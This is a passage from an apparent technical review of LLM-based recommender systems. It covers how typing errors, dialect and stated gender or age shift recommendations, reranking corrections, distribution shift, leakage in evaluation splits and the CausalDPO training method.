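However, a model can be sensitive to the order of a user's history without ranking more accurately when that order is chronological. Zheng and colleagues shuffled users' histories of video game purchases and gave them to a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B that scores one candidate at a time. NDCG@10 averaged 0.596 with shuffled histories and 0.598 with chronological ones, but its standard deviation was 0.085, compared with 0.030 for the conventional recommender SASRec.

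This dataset has only about 3.4 purchases per user, so it contains little information about changing tastes. A better test would use long histories and compare the model's accuracy with the items in their true order to its accuracy after shuffling. If the model is more accurate with the true order, it is using information about recent taste, which would be lost if it were made to ignore the order.

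## Typing errors, dialect and stated identity

Sensitivity to wording affects users unequally because different groups write differently. Someone who types on a phone or has a tremor makes more errors, and a speaker of Indian English phrases a request differently from a speaker of Southern American English. If such differences change the recommendations, some groups get a different and possibly worse service for the same request. Order effects, by contrast, fall on all users alike if the service shuffles its candidates at random.

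An average over all users can hide a large drop in accuracy for a small group. Suppose a tenth of a service's users make frequent typing errors, and these errors cut their hit rate from 40% to 20%. The overall hit rate falls only from 40% to 38%.

### Grammar changes and typing errors

Lacalamita's April 2026 thesis *PARSE* tested how grammar and typing errors affect film requests. Each of the 200 base prompts gives a first name and a mood, then describes what the person wants, such as a film that is "raw" and not "over-marketed fluff". The prompts contain no viewing history. The model has to return exactly ten titles. Lacalamita ran GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek LLM 7B at temperature 0. All three models are small or old by current standards.

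Lacalamita took seven grammar changes, such as dropping "is" or "the", from a catalogue of features of varieties of English. Applying every combination of them produced 127 (2⁷ − 1) variants of each prompt. Six more variants each had a different kind of typing error. Five of these errors altered about 60% of the characters in 15% of the words, by hitting neighbouring keys, swapping, doubling or deleting letters, or misplacing spaces. The sixth shuffled the inner letters of every word of four letters or more, turning "watched" into "wceahtd".

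The thesis includes a rerun baseline. Over ten runs of the same prompt, the lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.90 to 0.95. For the reworded prompts, however, Lacalamita measured what kind of films the models recommended instead of how far the lists overlapped. The table shows changes in the films' average rating on IMDb, a website where users rate films from 1 to 10, and in the number of users who had rated them, which indicates how well known they are:

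| | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.2 | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rating** | | | |
| Standard deviation between reruns | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Grammar changes | −0.01 to +0.01 | +0.01 to +0.03 | −0.03 to −0.02 |
| Misplaced spaces | +0.03 | +0.63 | +0.33 |
| Shuffled letters | +0.04 | +0.36 | +0.23 |
| **Number of ratings** | | | |
| Grammar changes | up 2–5% | up 12–19% | up 0–4% |
| Misplaced spaces | up 16% | 4.9 times | 1.9 times |
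| Shuffled letters | up 18% | 2.7 times | 1.6 times |

The effects of grammar on the average rating are about as small as the variation between reruns. This comparison could miss real effects, because an average over 200 prompts is much more precise than a single run. But only one of the 21 estimates (seven changes on three models) was significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce.

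All seven grammar changes led Llama to recommend significantly better-known films, and three had the same effect on GPT-4o-mini. A tester who looked only at the average rating would have missed this.

Some of the grammar variants also lose information. With all seven changes applied, "the stuff I put on with friends in the evening" becomes "stuff I put on friends evening". Each change occurs in some variety of English, but few people would write the combination, so the results are weak evidence of how the models treat real dialect speakers.

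Typing errors had larger effects, and every significant change in popularity was towards better-known films. If the errors had disrupted the lists at random, some would have shifted towards lesser-known films. Lacalamita's explanation is that when a model can't interpret a request, it recommends famous, well-liked films that it might recommend to anyone. The higher average rating therefore doesn't mean that the recommendations are better. A user who asked for something that isn't over-marketed gets a blockbuster, and can't tell that the same request without the errors would have led to other films. Misplaced spaces also raised the share of action films in Llama's lists by 16 percentage points and lowered the share of dramas by 10.

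Llama returned a usable list for every base prompt but failed to do so for 71 of the 1,200 prompts with typing errors, often because it misread them as requests for "explicit content" and refused. The ratings in the table leave out these failures, so they understate the harm. However, Lacalamita tested only one level of error, and real typing rarely garbles words this badly, so the thesis is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size for ordinary users.

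Lacalamita also tested whether the same error affects some groups more than others. The prompts included first names common among men or women in eight countries, and the tests checked whether the effects of errors varied with country, gender or mood. None of the 63 tests for grammar changes was significant, and only three of the 54 for typing errors were, again about as many as chance would produce. These results suggest that any inequality would come from some groups making more errors, not from the models treating the same error differently, though a first name is only a weak signal of identity.

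The thesis tested dialect rewrites in a separate study, not in the film study, although its abstract mentions them alongside recommendations. In that separate study, the same models judged whether it was acceptable to share a student's personal information. GPT-4o-mini wrote the dialect versions, and some verge on caricature, such as "book guru" for "university librarian" in youth slang.

One result from the privacy study bears on unequal service. Without typing errors, Llama gave a usable answer to nearly every prompt in both standard English and African American English. When the prompts contained typing errors, it failed on 19% of the standard English prompts and 45% of the African American English prompts. The same errors can therefore do more damage when the request is already in a less standard form. Nobody has yet run this comparison on the film requests.

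### Slips of the tongue

People who speak to an assistant make other kinds of error. Teleki, Shi and colleagues, in *I want a horror*, studied slips in which a speaker says the wrong word and immediately corrects it, as in "I want a horror comedy movie" from someone who wants a comedy. In 228 written conversations where one person recommends films to another, they inserted an opposite genre before a share of the genre nouns, from none to all, and asked five models, all now old, for 20 recommendations each.

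When a slip came before every eligible noun, GPT-4o-mini's hit rate in the top ten fell by 31%, from 39 hits to 27. At lower rates of slips, Llama 3 8B's hit rate rose by up to 19%, from 32 hits to 38. Both percentages are based on small numbers of hits. At the rates closest to natural speech, with slips before 10% to 30% of the nouns, no model gained or lost more than six hits.

Teleki and colleagues suggest that Llama may have benefited from the greater variety of genres, but a gain of six hits could easily be chance. GPT-4o-mini's loss is more credible, because it lost 9 to 12 hits at each of the three highest rates they report.

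It is also unclear whether the model is at fault. Horror comedy is a real genre, and a listener could use a pause or change of tone to work out which word to ignore, but a transcript has neither. The slip seems to add a fact to the request, as some paraphrases do, so a different list may be a reasonable response to the words the model received.

### Requests in different dialects

Venkateswaran, Ang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of dialect in recommendation, reported in *An Investigation of Linguistic Biases in LLM-Based Recommendations*. They gave each model only the names of 100 Indian and 100 American restaurants and asked for the best 20. They wrote ten questions in each of Southern American English, Indian English, and a mixture of Hindi and English. For every question they drew 20 different lists so that the result would not depend on a few names.

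The table gives the average difference in the number of Indian restaurants among the 20, compared with requests in Southern American English:

| Model | Hindi-English | Indian English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.90 more | 3.78 more |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.54 more | 2.09 more |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | No significant difference | 3.08 more |
| Mistral 7B | No significant difference | No significant difference |
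| gpt-oss-20b | Fewer | No significant difference |
| gpt-oss-120b | No significant difference | No significant difference |

With the larger Llama model, switching the prompt from Southern American English to Hindi-English replaced almost six American restaurants, or 30% of the list, with Indian ones. The effect was absent in two other models and reversed in a third.

Venkateswaran and colleagues suggest that the gpt-oss models vary less because they reason better. But the researchers may have missed real differences because they had less data on these models. They kept only answers with exactly 20 names, and judging by their statistics, far fewer gpt-oss answers than Llama answers qualified.

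The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the questions differ in more than dialect. One of the Southern questions asks for "down-home restaurants", which suggests traditional American cooking, so a list with more American places is a good answer. Second, the questions have no version in standard American English, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference comes from Indian English producing more Indian restaurants and how much from Southern English producing more American ones.

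Even so, Llama's shift towards Indian restaurants is more likely to come from an association between this way of writing and Indian culture than from the change in tokens alone. If only the tokens mattered, there would be no particular reason to expect more Indian food. Hindi words in the request might favour restaurants with Hindi words in their names, without any assumption about the user. But the Indian English questions also raised the number of Indian restaurants, and they contain no Hindi words.

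The researchers ran a similar test with Walmart products in seven categories, and the results are harder to interpret. When the request was in Hindi-English, Llama-3.1-70B chose more sports, exercise, clothing and home products, and fewer beauty and personal care products. Taste in food doesn't explain this, but gender might. In two of the ten Hindi-English questions, the verb form shows that the speaker is male ("kar sakta hoon" and "le aata hoon"), whereas English verbs don't mark the speaker's gender. A version with feminine verbs would test this explanation.

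### Bias or a fair inference about taste

Whether a recommender should use dialect in this way is debatable. The argument in favour is that recommenders always work from incomplete evidence, and when a service knows nothing else about a user, the way they write may be the only clue to what they like. If people who write Indian English do choose Indian restaurants more often, ignoring their dialect would make their recommendations worse on average. Collaborative filtering also uses what similar people liked, and few users object to that.

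This argument depends on which restaurants each group chooses, which can be checked. One reasonable standard is that the mix of restaurants in the list should match the mix that people choose. By that standard, a shift of 3.78 places in 20 is right if Indian restaurants' share of choices is about 19 percentage points higher among Indian English writers than among Southerners. If the true gap is five points, the model exaggerates it nearly fourfold. Venkateswaran and colleagues had no data on what the writers of each dialect choose, so their results can't show whether the shift is accurate.

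The argument against inferring cuisine from identity is that the user asked for good restaurants and said nothing about cuisine. Even an inference that is right on average is wrong for some members of the group, such as an Indian student in a new city who wants to try the local food. These users may not notice, because the assistant doesn't tell them it has narrowed the choice. Venkateswaran and colleagues accept that such inferences may sometimes match real patterns, but warn that they can reinforce stereotypes and reduce variety. They also object to steering people with information they never chose to give.

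The two sides disagree less once the system knows more about the user. Dialect is weak evidence of taste compared with a record of 25 restaurants the user has enjoyed, so a well-designed recommender should rely on dialect much less when it has such a record. The dialect study gave the models no histories and notes that the effect may be smaller with them. If the effect stayed at six restaurants in 20 for users with long, clear histories, it would be hard to defend as inference about taste.

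### Stating gender or age outright

Gan and Dong tested a case in which the system does have a history. They took the usual prompt with 25 films or songs and added one sentence, such as "The user's profile: gender is female." Other versions stated an age group (young adult, middle-aged or older), or both gender and age. The added sentence describes the user but does not instruct the model to act on that information.

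Their framework, PromptShift, compares the resulting change in the top 20 (again 1 − RBO) with the average change for the three paraphrases described earlier:

| Model | Films: total change | Films: excess over paraphrases | Songs: total change | Songs: excess over paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.571 | 0.076 | 0.638 | 0.027 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.526 | 0.062 | 0.616 | 0.033 |
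| Qwen3-8B | 0.522 | 0.070 | 0.624 | 0.049 |

The excess is positive in all six cases but small, at about 12–13% of the total change for films and 4–8% for songs. Someone who compared the lists with and without the sentence, but had no paraphrases as a baseline, would blame gender and age for changes that mostly occur under any rewording.

The paraphrases are an imperfect control because they reword an existing sentence, whereas the identity prompt adds a new one, and adding any sentence might change the list more than rewording does. Adding an irrelevant detail, such as the user's account type, would be a closer match. The paper also gives no confidence intervals, which matters most for the smallest differences.

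A change in the list does not have to follow any group's tastes, so Gan and Dong also measure its direction. They first calculate the popularity φ of each item within a group, which is the number of members who liked it divided by the number who liked the group's favourite item. For groups with fewer than 30 members, they blend this value with the one for all users. The excess popularity of item i in group g is then:

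Δφ(i, g) = φ(i, g) − φ(i, all users)

Suppose 220 women liked a film and 400 liked the women's favourite, so φ is 0.55 for women. Among all users, 900 liked the film and 2,000 liked the overall favourite, so φ is 0.45. The film's excess popularity among women is the difference, 0.10. A film that everybody likes has a high φ in every group but an excess close to zero.

SliceShift is the average excess popularity of the list with the identity sentence, minus that of the list without it. A positive value means the list moved towards items that are especially popular in the stated group. Average SliceShift ranged from 0.055 to 0.068 in the six cases. For films, the value would be 0.06 if the sentence replaced six of the 20 films, each with an excess of −0.10, with six that each had an excess of +0.10. The values for songs are on a different scale because Gan and Dong converted song popularity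 into percentile ranks.

These results suggest that the models follow the tastes of the stated group and don't just react to an extra sentence. However, the paper reports SliceShift only for the identity prompts, so we don't know how far ordinary paraphrases move a list in the same direction. Stating the wrong gender would be another useful check. If the model follows the stated gender, a woman described as male should get more of the films that men like, even with the same history.

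The results also do not show whether the identity sentence made the recommendations worse. Gan and Dong report accuracy for lists made with the sentence, before and after a correction, but not for lists based on the history alone. Without that comparison, which would need no new data, it remains unclear here too whether the sentence's effect reflects bias or fair inference.

### Reranking to reduce the group effect

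PromptShift's correction changes the order of the recommendations after the model has produced them. The model generates 30 candidates, and the first five keep their places. Each of the others gets a score that combines its original rank with its popularity in the stated group:

score = α × r + (1 − α) × (1 − φ)

Here r falls from about 0.92 for the model's first choice to 0.2 for its last, and φ is the item's popularity in the group. The weight α can range from 0.5 to 0.9 and is higher for users whose history contains many of the group's popular items, because recommending such items fits their known taste.

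For example, a film in tenth place that is popular in the group (φ = 0.8) has r = 0.46, and a film in 25th place that is not (φ = 0.1) has r = 0.22. With α = 0.7, they score 0.38 and 0.43, so the second film moves ahead of the first and may enter the top 20. With α = 0.9, they score 0.43 and 0.29, and the order stays the same.

On average over the six cases, the correction reduced SliceShift from 0.061 to 0.023. The total change from the list based on history alone fell from 0.583 to 0.542, close to the average of 0.530 for paraphrases. Penalizing items that are popular among all users slightly increased SliceShift and lowered the hit rate from 84% to 74%.

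On average, NDCG@20 fell only slightly with the correction, from 0.496 to 0.487, and the hit rate rose from 84% to 88%. The loss was larger for songs, where NDCG@20 fell by about 0.05 with both GPT-5.6 Terra and Qwen3-8B. A service would therefore need to test the correction on its own model and catalogue.

If a service takes a user's gender or age from their account and adds it to the prompt, leaving it out is simpler than reranking. Reranking is more useful when users mention these facts themselves in a conversation. But it pushes down items that are popular in the group even if the model would have recommended them without the identity sentence.

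### Buyers with different needs

Some facts about a person should change the recommendations they get. In *Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat*, Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026) put a short description of the buyer before an otherwise unchanged shopping question. The ten buyers described included the founder of a small American company, a purchasing executive at a large one, and a finance manager in Germany. The researchers have a commercial interest in how assistants present brands, as they did in their work on paraphrases.

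They ran each combination of buyer and question ten times, about 2,000 runs in total, and compared the sets of recommended brands:

| Model and reasoning effort | Jaccard similarity, same buyer | Jaccard similarity, different buyers |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-mini, low | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| gpt-5.4-mini, high | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| claude-sonnet-4-6, low | 0.42 | 0.22 |

The brands changed more between buyers than between reruns for the same buyer, and the 95% confidence intervals for all three differences exclude zero. The two columns are not quite comparable, because the first compares sets of brands pooled from five runs each and the second compares sets pooled from ten. Claude answered only four of the eight questions, so its larger difference is less certain.

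Jack and colleagues consider whether this is a strength. An assistant that recommends the same software to a lone founder and a corporate executive is ignoring relevant information. A German finance manager may need accounting software that handles German tax rules, so a usable answer may require a different list. These descriptions mostly concern the buyer's job, company and country, which affect what a product has to do, usually more than gender and age do. The study establishes that the assistants respond to such facts, but the researchers did not check whether the new brands suited the buyers.

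Between 20% and 29% of the well-known market leaders changed from one buyer to another, compared with 39% to 75% of the mid-sized brands. The researchers did not have enough data to calculate a rerun baseline for each kind of brand, so mid-sized brands may just change more often, even when the buyer stays the same.

The recommendations were also more stable for some buyers than for others. When the researchers repeated the questions for the same buyer, the similarity between the recommendations was 0.65 for an American online retailer but 0.27 for the German finance manager. Their explanation is that the retailer's description points to a narrow set of products, whereas the manager could use German, European or global brands. An evaluation that uses the same rerun baseline for every group would therefore overstate the effect of wording for some groups and miss it for others.

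### Comparing groups and balancing the training data

A common measure of unequal treatment is the sensitive-to-neutral similarity range (SNSR). For each group, it uses the average similarity between the recommendation list for a neutral prompt and the list for a prompt that states the group. SNSR is the highest of these averages minus the lowest. If the average is 0.85 for "male" and 0.80 for "female", SNSR is 0.05.

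Sah, Lian and colleagues calculated SNSR for Gemini 1.5 Flash, an older model, in *Uncertainty and Fairness Awareness in LLM-Based Recommendation Systems*. Their prompts requested 25 films or songs for a fan of a particular director or musician, covering 1,000 of each, and varied eight attributes of the fan. For films, using Jaccard similarity, SNSR was 0.26 for religion and 0.15 for continent, but only about 0.03 for gender and age. They report that the disparities persist when the prompts contain typing errors or are in other languages. In their example, the prompt that states an identity also adds "Based on my personality", so identity may not account for the whole change.

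SNSR can miss large differences between groups. Suppose that stating "male" replaces half of the neutral list, and stating "female" replaces the same half with completely different films. Both lists are equally similar to the neutral one, so SNSR is zero, even though half of the recommendations differ between men and women. Comparing the two lists directly for the same history avoids this problem.

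Goksu and colleagues used both measures to test whether balanced training data would make a fine-tuned recommender treat groups more equally. Of the 4,995 MovieLens users in their study, 3,620 were men and 1,375 were women. They kept the total at 99,900 training examples but took half from each gender, which meant about 14 examples per man and 36 per woman instead of 20 for everyone. In a separate version, they balanced users under 35 with older ones. The gap in the table is the difference in HR@10 between the two groups when the prompt states neither gender nor age:

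| Training data | HR@10 | Gap between groups (percentage points) | SNSR | Similarity between the two groups' lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, compared by gender | 12.47% | 0.45 | 0.052 | 0.811 |
| Balanced by gender | 11.32% | 1.21 | 0.064 | 0.792 |
| Original, compared by age | 12.47% | 0.69 | 0.002 | 0.841 |
| Balanced by age | 12.39% | 0.38 | 0.008 | 0.847 |

Balancing by gender made every figure worse and reduced hits by about 57. Balancing by age narrowed the gap but raised SNSR. The results may differ because balancing by age changed the data much less. Older users contributed about 23 examples each and younger ones 18, so no group lost many. Balancing by gender removed nearly a third of the men's examples and replaced them with extra examples from the same 1,375 women, which may have added little new information.

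With these numbers of users, the difference between two hit rates near 12% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so none of the gaps between groups in the table is clearly different from zero. Changes in the gaps between versions are not a reliable sign of progress either, because each version comes from a single training run.

The same caution applies to another method Goksu and colleagues tried, which added 7,683 questions and answers about film genres and plots to the training data. The gap fell to 0.10 points for gender and 0.32 for age, and HR@10 fell slightly to 12.24%. SNSR fell for gender but rose for age. Repeating the training with several random seeds would show whether any of these differences are larger than the variation between runs on the same data.

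## When the users, the items or the period change

A recommender's average accuracy can fall because the mix of users has changed, even if its recommendations get no worse for anyone. It can also fall because users with similar histories now choose different items than before. The two causes need different remedies, so an evaluation should separate them.

### Different users or different choices

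Let P(H) be the share of a service's users who have interaction history H, and P(item | H) the probability that a user with that history chooses a given item next. Multiplying them gives the probability of meeting that history and that choice together:

P(H, item) = P(H) × P(item | H)

If P(H) changes, the service has different users. If P(item | H) changes, similar users make different choices. Suppose a film service has two groups of users, A and B, and both changes happen in turn:

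| | Share of users, A / B | Hit rate in A | Hit rate in B | Overall hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 80% / 20% | 12% | 8% | 11.2% |
| More users like B join | 50% / 50% | 12% | 8% | 10.0% |
| Group A's choices change | 50% / 50% | 10% | 8% | 9.0% |

The overall hit rate falls by 2.2 percentage points. The new mix of users accounts for 1.2 points and the change in group A for 1.0. In general, if w is a group's share of users, h is its hit rate and a prime marks the later value:

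loss = Σ(w − w′)h + Σw′(h − h′)

The first sum is the loss from the change in mix, and the second is the loss within groups. The split between them depends on the order of calculation. If group A's decline is calculated first, while A still makes up 80% of users, it accounts for 1.6 points and the new mix for only 0.6. Averaging the two orders gives 1.3 points for the decline and 0.9 for the mix, so a report should state which method it used.

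Retraining on recent data may recover the points lost in group A, because the model has learned choices that are out of date. It may not recover those lost to the change in the mix of users, because the recommender served group B poorly from the start.

The accuracy of this calculation depends on how users are grouped. Group A's hit rate could also fall because its new members have shorter histories, which is a change in P(H) within the group. Finer groups reduce this problem but contain fewer users, so their hit rates are less precise. In a group of 1,000 users with a hit rate near 10%, the standard error is about one percentage point, so a fall of one point could be due to chance.

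An LLM recommender also depends on how its users write, which differs between populations, as the dialect tests showed. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) examined this for general language models, not recommenders. It used GPT-4o to judge a model trained on prompts from one period against a model trained on prompts from the test period. With more months between training and test, the prompts differed more and the first model lost more often. The pattern was similar across user groups and regions. Topics change along with wording, so wording alone may not have caused the losses.

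### Kinds of shift and how tests create them

Researchers distinguish several kinds of shift and have a usual way of simulating each in tests. A cold-start user or item has no records in the training data.

| Shift | What changes | How a test creates it | What the test fails to imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal | The period | Train on records before a date and test on later ones | Regular retraining, and the recommender's own influence on later choices |
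| Popularity | How choices divide between popular and obscure items | Sample test records so that obscure items count as much as popular ones | Real demand, which is rarely even and moves towards particular items |
| Exposure | Which items users get to see | Show items at random, or fill in missing ratings with a model's estimates | A real display, where users see selected items and ignore most of them |
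| Domain | The product category, platform or country | Train on one category and test on another | A new platform or country, if both categories come from the same website |
| Cold-start users | Who uses the service | Leave every record of some users out of training | A new population, if the tester picks those users at random |
| Cold-start items | What the catalogue contains | Keep items in the test that appeared after the cutoff date | The newest items, if a filter drops those with few interactions |

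Exposure shift arises because a record includes only what a user chose from the items on display. A film the service never showed looks the same in the data as one the user saw and rejected.

A split by date creates several of these shifts at once. *SplitLight* (Volodkevich, Anikin and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool for checking datasets and splits, and applies it to six public datasets. In a test set made of the latest 10% of interactions, 82.6% of the MovieLens 20M users were new. All the test users in the shopping datasets Diginetica and Dressipi were new, because a typical "user" there is a session of a few minutes. In Diginetica's test period, the share of interactions with new items rose from about 20% to 40%. A lower score on such a test could therefore come from new users, new items or changed tastes.

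New items can sharply lower the measured accuracy of conventional recommenders. Volodkevich and colleagues trained SASRec, which identifies items only by number, and tested it with and without new (cold-start) items. Including them lowered NDCG@10 by 28% on Dressipi, where they made up a third of the targets, and left it unchanged on MovieLens 1M, where they made up 0.5%. (The paper reports 20% as the largest fall, but its own figures give 28%.) An LLM recommender can use the title of an item that was not in its training data, so it should have its clearest advantage on new items, but many evaluations remove them by default.

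### How holding out the last item leaks the future

The most common test, called leave-one-out, hides each user's last item and trains the model on everything else. Suppose Anna's last record is a little-known film that she watched in March, and thousands of other people watched it after it became a hit in July. Their records are in the training data, so the model can recommend the film to Anna in March because of its later success, using data that a real service would not have had at the time.

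*Data Processing for Offline Evaluation in Recommender Systems* (2026) notes that the same problem can affect any split that cuts each user's history separately. A single cutoff date for all users comes closest to real use. However, *Time to Split* (Gusak, Volodkevich and colleagues, 2025) found that 77.3% of 75 papers from three leading conferences used leave-one-out or a variant of it. Only five (6.7%) used a single cutoff date and had the model predict the next item.

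Volodkevich and colleagues measured the leak. Under leave-one-out, the training and test periods overlapped almost completely, and most hidden items benefited from later data. In Diginetica the share was 89%. They also trained SASRec under both kinds of split, with five random seeds each:

| Dataset | NDCG@10, last item of each user | NDCG@10, split by date | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 1M | 0.186 | 0.091 | −51% |
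| MovieLens 20M | 0.160 | 0.084 | −48% |
| Zvuk (music) | 0.259 | 0.153 | −41% |
| Amazon Beauty | 0.057 | 0.035 | −39% |
| Diginetica | 0.166 | 0.144 | −13% |
| Dressipi | 0.132 | 0.134 | +2% |

A split by date also tests different users and leaves less recent data for training, so the leak does not explain all of these differences. The number of leaking items also does not predict the size of the difference, which was only 13% on Diginetica. Still, the comparison shows that a leave-one-out score can be twice the same model's score on later data.

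MovieLens has further problems as a test of changing tastes. The median user of MovieLens 1M was active for about an hour, and more than half of the ratings share a timestamp with another rating by the same user. People were probably rating films they had seen over many years, in whatever order the site listed them. Shuffling the tied ratings lowered SASRec's leave-one-out score by up to 9.5%, which suggests that the model had learned this artificial order. Splitting the data by date doesn't fully solve the problem, because most ratings arrived early and the latest 10% span more than two years.

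After choosing a cutoff date, a tester must decide which later items the model should predict. Gusak and colleagues consider it most realistic to predict every later item in turn, adding each one to the user's history before predicting the next. Averaging each user's results before averaging across users prevents very active users from dominating the score.

A very simple method can score well even under this procedure. *An Embarrassingly Simple Graph Heuristic Reveals Shortcut-Solvable Benchmarks for Sequential Recommendation* (2026) used it on six datasets. On all of them except MovieLens 1M, a graph heuristic had higher recall in the first ten recommendations than trained sequence models and generative recommenders. A good score after a date split therefore does not prove that a model has learned how tastes develop.

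Future information can leak into an LLM recommender even when the interaction records are split by date, because the model's training text may come from after the cutoff date and may even include the test data.

### How quickly accuracy falls

One of the clearest measurements of decline comes from Spotify. *Efficient Dataset Selection for Continual Adaptation of Generative Recommenders* (2026) trained HSTU, a recommender design from Meta, on the music and podcast records of about 10,000 people up to 1 January 2022. It then tested the model on later listening without retraining. These are its scores relative to the initial one:

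| Test period | NDCG@10 | HR@10 |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 0.970 | 0.970 |
| One month | 0.919 | 0.943 |
| One year | 0.882 | 0.903 |
| Three years | 0.691 | 0.630 |

HSTU generates the next item in a sequence from item IDs and actions such as skipping a track, without using any text. The figures therefore show how quickly listening data go out of date, not how quickly an LLM recommender would decline.

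Most of the first year's loss occurred within a month. However, other tables in the paper describe their test periods as "up to" a week or a year. If this table's periods are defined the same way, each figure is an average over the whole period, and accuracy at the end of the year was below 0.882. The paper does not specify which data produced the initial score, so part of the first week's drop may come from switching from familiar to unseen records. It also reports results for only one cutoff date and does not separate the effect of new tracks from that of changed tastes.

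Regular retraining recovered much of the loss. The researchers updated the model every six months and counted the recovery from full retraining on all new data as 100%. Adding a random fifth of the new data recovered 38% of the lost NDCG@50 after one year and 42% after three. Recovery rose to 72% and 78% when they instead chose a varied set of listening histories that would change the model's weights in much the same way as the latest month's data.

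How quickly accuracy declines over time depends on the users. *Do Recommendation Algorithms Work When Users Are LLM Agents?* (2026) tested conventional recommenders on Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. No model became systematically less accurate as the gap between training and test grew, and several improved slightly. On a service with many automated users, a recommender could therefore look more stable over time than it is for the human users. SASRec also did no better than a much simpler method based on similar items, which suggests that the order of the agents' actions carried little information.

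### Language models and conventional recommenders

Goel, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *HORIZON*, designed a test that separates new users from a new period. They merged all categories of Amazon reviews into one history per user, trained on records from before 2020, and defined four tests:

| | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the training data | No intended shift | New period |
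| New users | New users | New users and new period |

BERT4Rec, a conventional sequence model, lost much of its accuracy on new users but remained competitive on the later period. The language models did not consistently beat specialized recommenders. They turned a user's history into ten search queries that a separate program matched to products, so a poor match could also lower their scores.

Goel and colleagues picked the new users in this test at random from people who were still active after the cutoff, so they are not a new population. BERT4Rec may have done poorly because many of the products were unfamiliar, rather than because the users were new. At the average of nine interactions per user, the 100,000 users it trained on would have interacted with less than 3% of the 34.5 million items.

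Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Distributionally Robust Generative Recommendation*, tested SASRec and eight LLM recommenders on both ordinary and shifted data. The LLM recommenders used Llama-3.1-8B. The shifted film test consists of each user's latest ratings, and the shifted book test imitates a change in exposure. The table gives HR@10 for four of the nine systems:

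| System | Films, ordinary | Films, shifted | Books, ordinary | Books, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.47% | 0.50% | 1.70% | 0.33% |
| BIGRec (fine-tuned LLM) | 0.66% | 0.53% | 1.64% | 0.53% |
| DMPO (LLM with preference training) | 0.63% | 0.44% | 1.61% | 0.19% |
| CausalDPO (their own method) | 0.79% | 0.61% | 1.77% | 0.64% |

On films, SASRec lost none of its hit rate, while the eight LLM recommenders lost between 8% and 35% of theirs. On books, SASRec lost 81% and the others lost between 61% and 88%, so neither type was more robust on both films and books. CausalDPO had the highest hit rate in all four columns, but on films it lost 23%, slightly more than BIGRec's 20%, so a method can be more accurate on shifted data even if it loses a larger share of its hit rate to the shift.

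SASRec was also suspiciously weak here. Its NDCG@10 on the ordinary film test was 0.0017, about one-fiftieth of its score on MovieLens 20M in the SplitLight tests. The datasets and rules differ, but a gap this large suggests a well-trained SASRec would have done much better, so the LLM recommenders' lead over it is weak evidence in their favor.

In *GenCAR*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared another LLM recommender, TallRec, using Qwen2.5-3B, with eight conventional methods under three shifts. On later film ratings, TallRec's recall over ten recommendations was 0.068, compared with 0.045 for the best conventional method. On coats shown at random, TallRec scored 0.064 and the best conventional method scored 0.073. On books with a popularity shift, TallRec scored 0.0070 and no conventional method exceeded 0.0002, which is close to what random choice among the 89,911 books would give.

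The book result may reflect the value of text more than the value of language models. A ninth conventional method, which started from numerical summaries of the books' text, scored 0.0046. It also beat TallRec on films, scoring 0.086. The paper gives no scores on unshifted data, so it doesn't show which system's performance fell most under the shift.

*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) tested whether a language model helps most with users whose tastes are changing. It used the small model TinyLlama-1.1B to summarize each month of a user's history as numbers, with data from 99,355 Amazon users. The resulting recommender tied with UniSRec, a conventional recommender that also uses item text, with an NDCG@10 of 0.0643 against 0.0641. It ranked items better both for users whose purchases changed most and for those whose purchases changed least. Removing the division into months lowered its score by less than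 2%.

The measure of change is also doubtful. Bae compares the product categories a user bought from in successive months and finds an average difference of 0.795 on a scale from 0 to 1. Someone who buys only headphones in May and only a coat in June would score 1 even if their tastes had stayed the same. Because users make so few purchases a month, a high score is weak evidence that their tastes have changed.

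None of these comparisons holds out a whole country or age group, so they provide no direct evidence of how an LLM recommender performs on a different population.

### Causal direct preference optimization

CausalDPO, the method from Zhao and colleagues, tries to stop a model from learning links that hold only under the conditions in its training data. During the COVID-19 lockdowns, for example, demand for medical supplies and for fitness equipment rose together. A model trained on that period may learn to recommend dumbbells to people who buy face masks, although neither purchase causes the other. The lockdown is a confounder because it caused both, and the link breaks when it ends.

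The method builds on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of items. For a prompt x, one item (y₊) is what the user chose and the other (y₋) is what the user did not choose. DPO minimizes the average of:

L = −log σ(β[log(π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x)) − log(π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x))])

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy from before DPO, β controls how strongly the differences count, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If β is 1 and both items start with a probability of 2%, the bracket is zero and the loss is 0.69. If training then raises the chosen item to 4% and lowers the other to 1%, the bracket becomes 1.39 and the loss falls to 0.22.

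The model can lower this loss by favouring any feature that is more common among chosen items than rejected ones. If the rejected items are drawn at random from the catalogue, the chosen ones will be more popular on average, so the model can lower the loss by favouring popular items regardless of the user's tastes. Zhao and colleagues found that DPO increased recommendations of popular items and reduced those of obscure ones. They also argue mathematically that the model relies more on such a feature with every training step. Their calculation of how fast this reliance grows assumes that every step has an equally strong effect, but in practice the effect weakens as the model learns to tell chosen items from rejected ones.

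CausalDPO first fine-tunes the model on users' histories, and then changes DPO as follows:

1. It takes the model's hidden states for a batch of examples and reduces each to a shorter vector.
2. A clustering program groups similar vectors. Each group stands for an unknown set of conditions, such as a season or a sales campaign, so the method needs no labels for them.
3. Every example receives a degree of membership in each group, proportional to e^(−D), where D is its distance from the group's centre. An example at distances 1 and 2 from two centres belongs 73% to the first and 27% to the second.
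4. The training objective adds a penalty when the model's outputs differ between groups:

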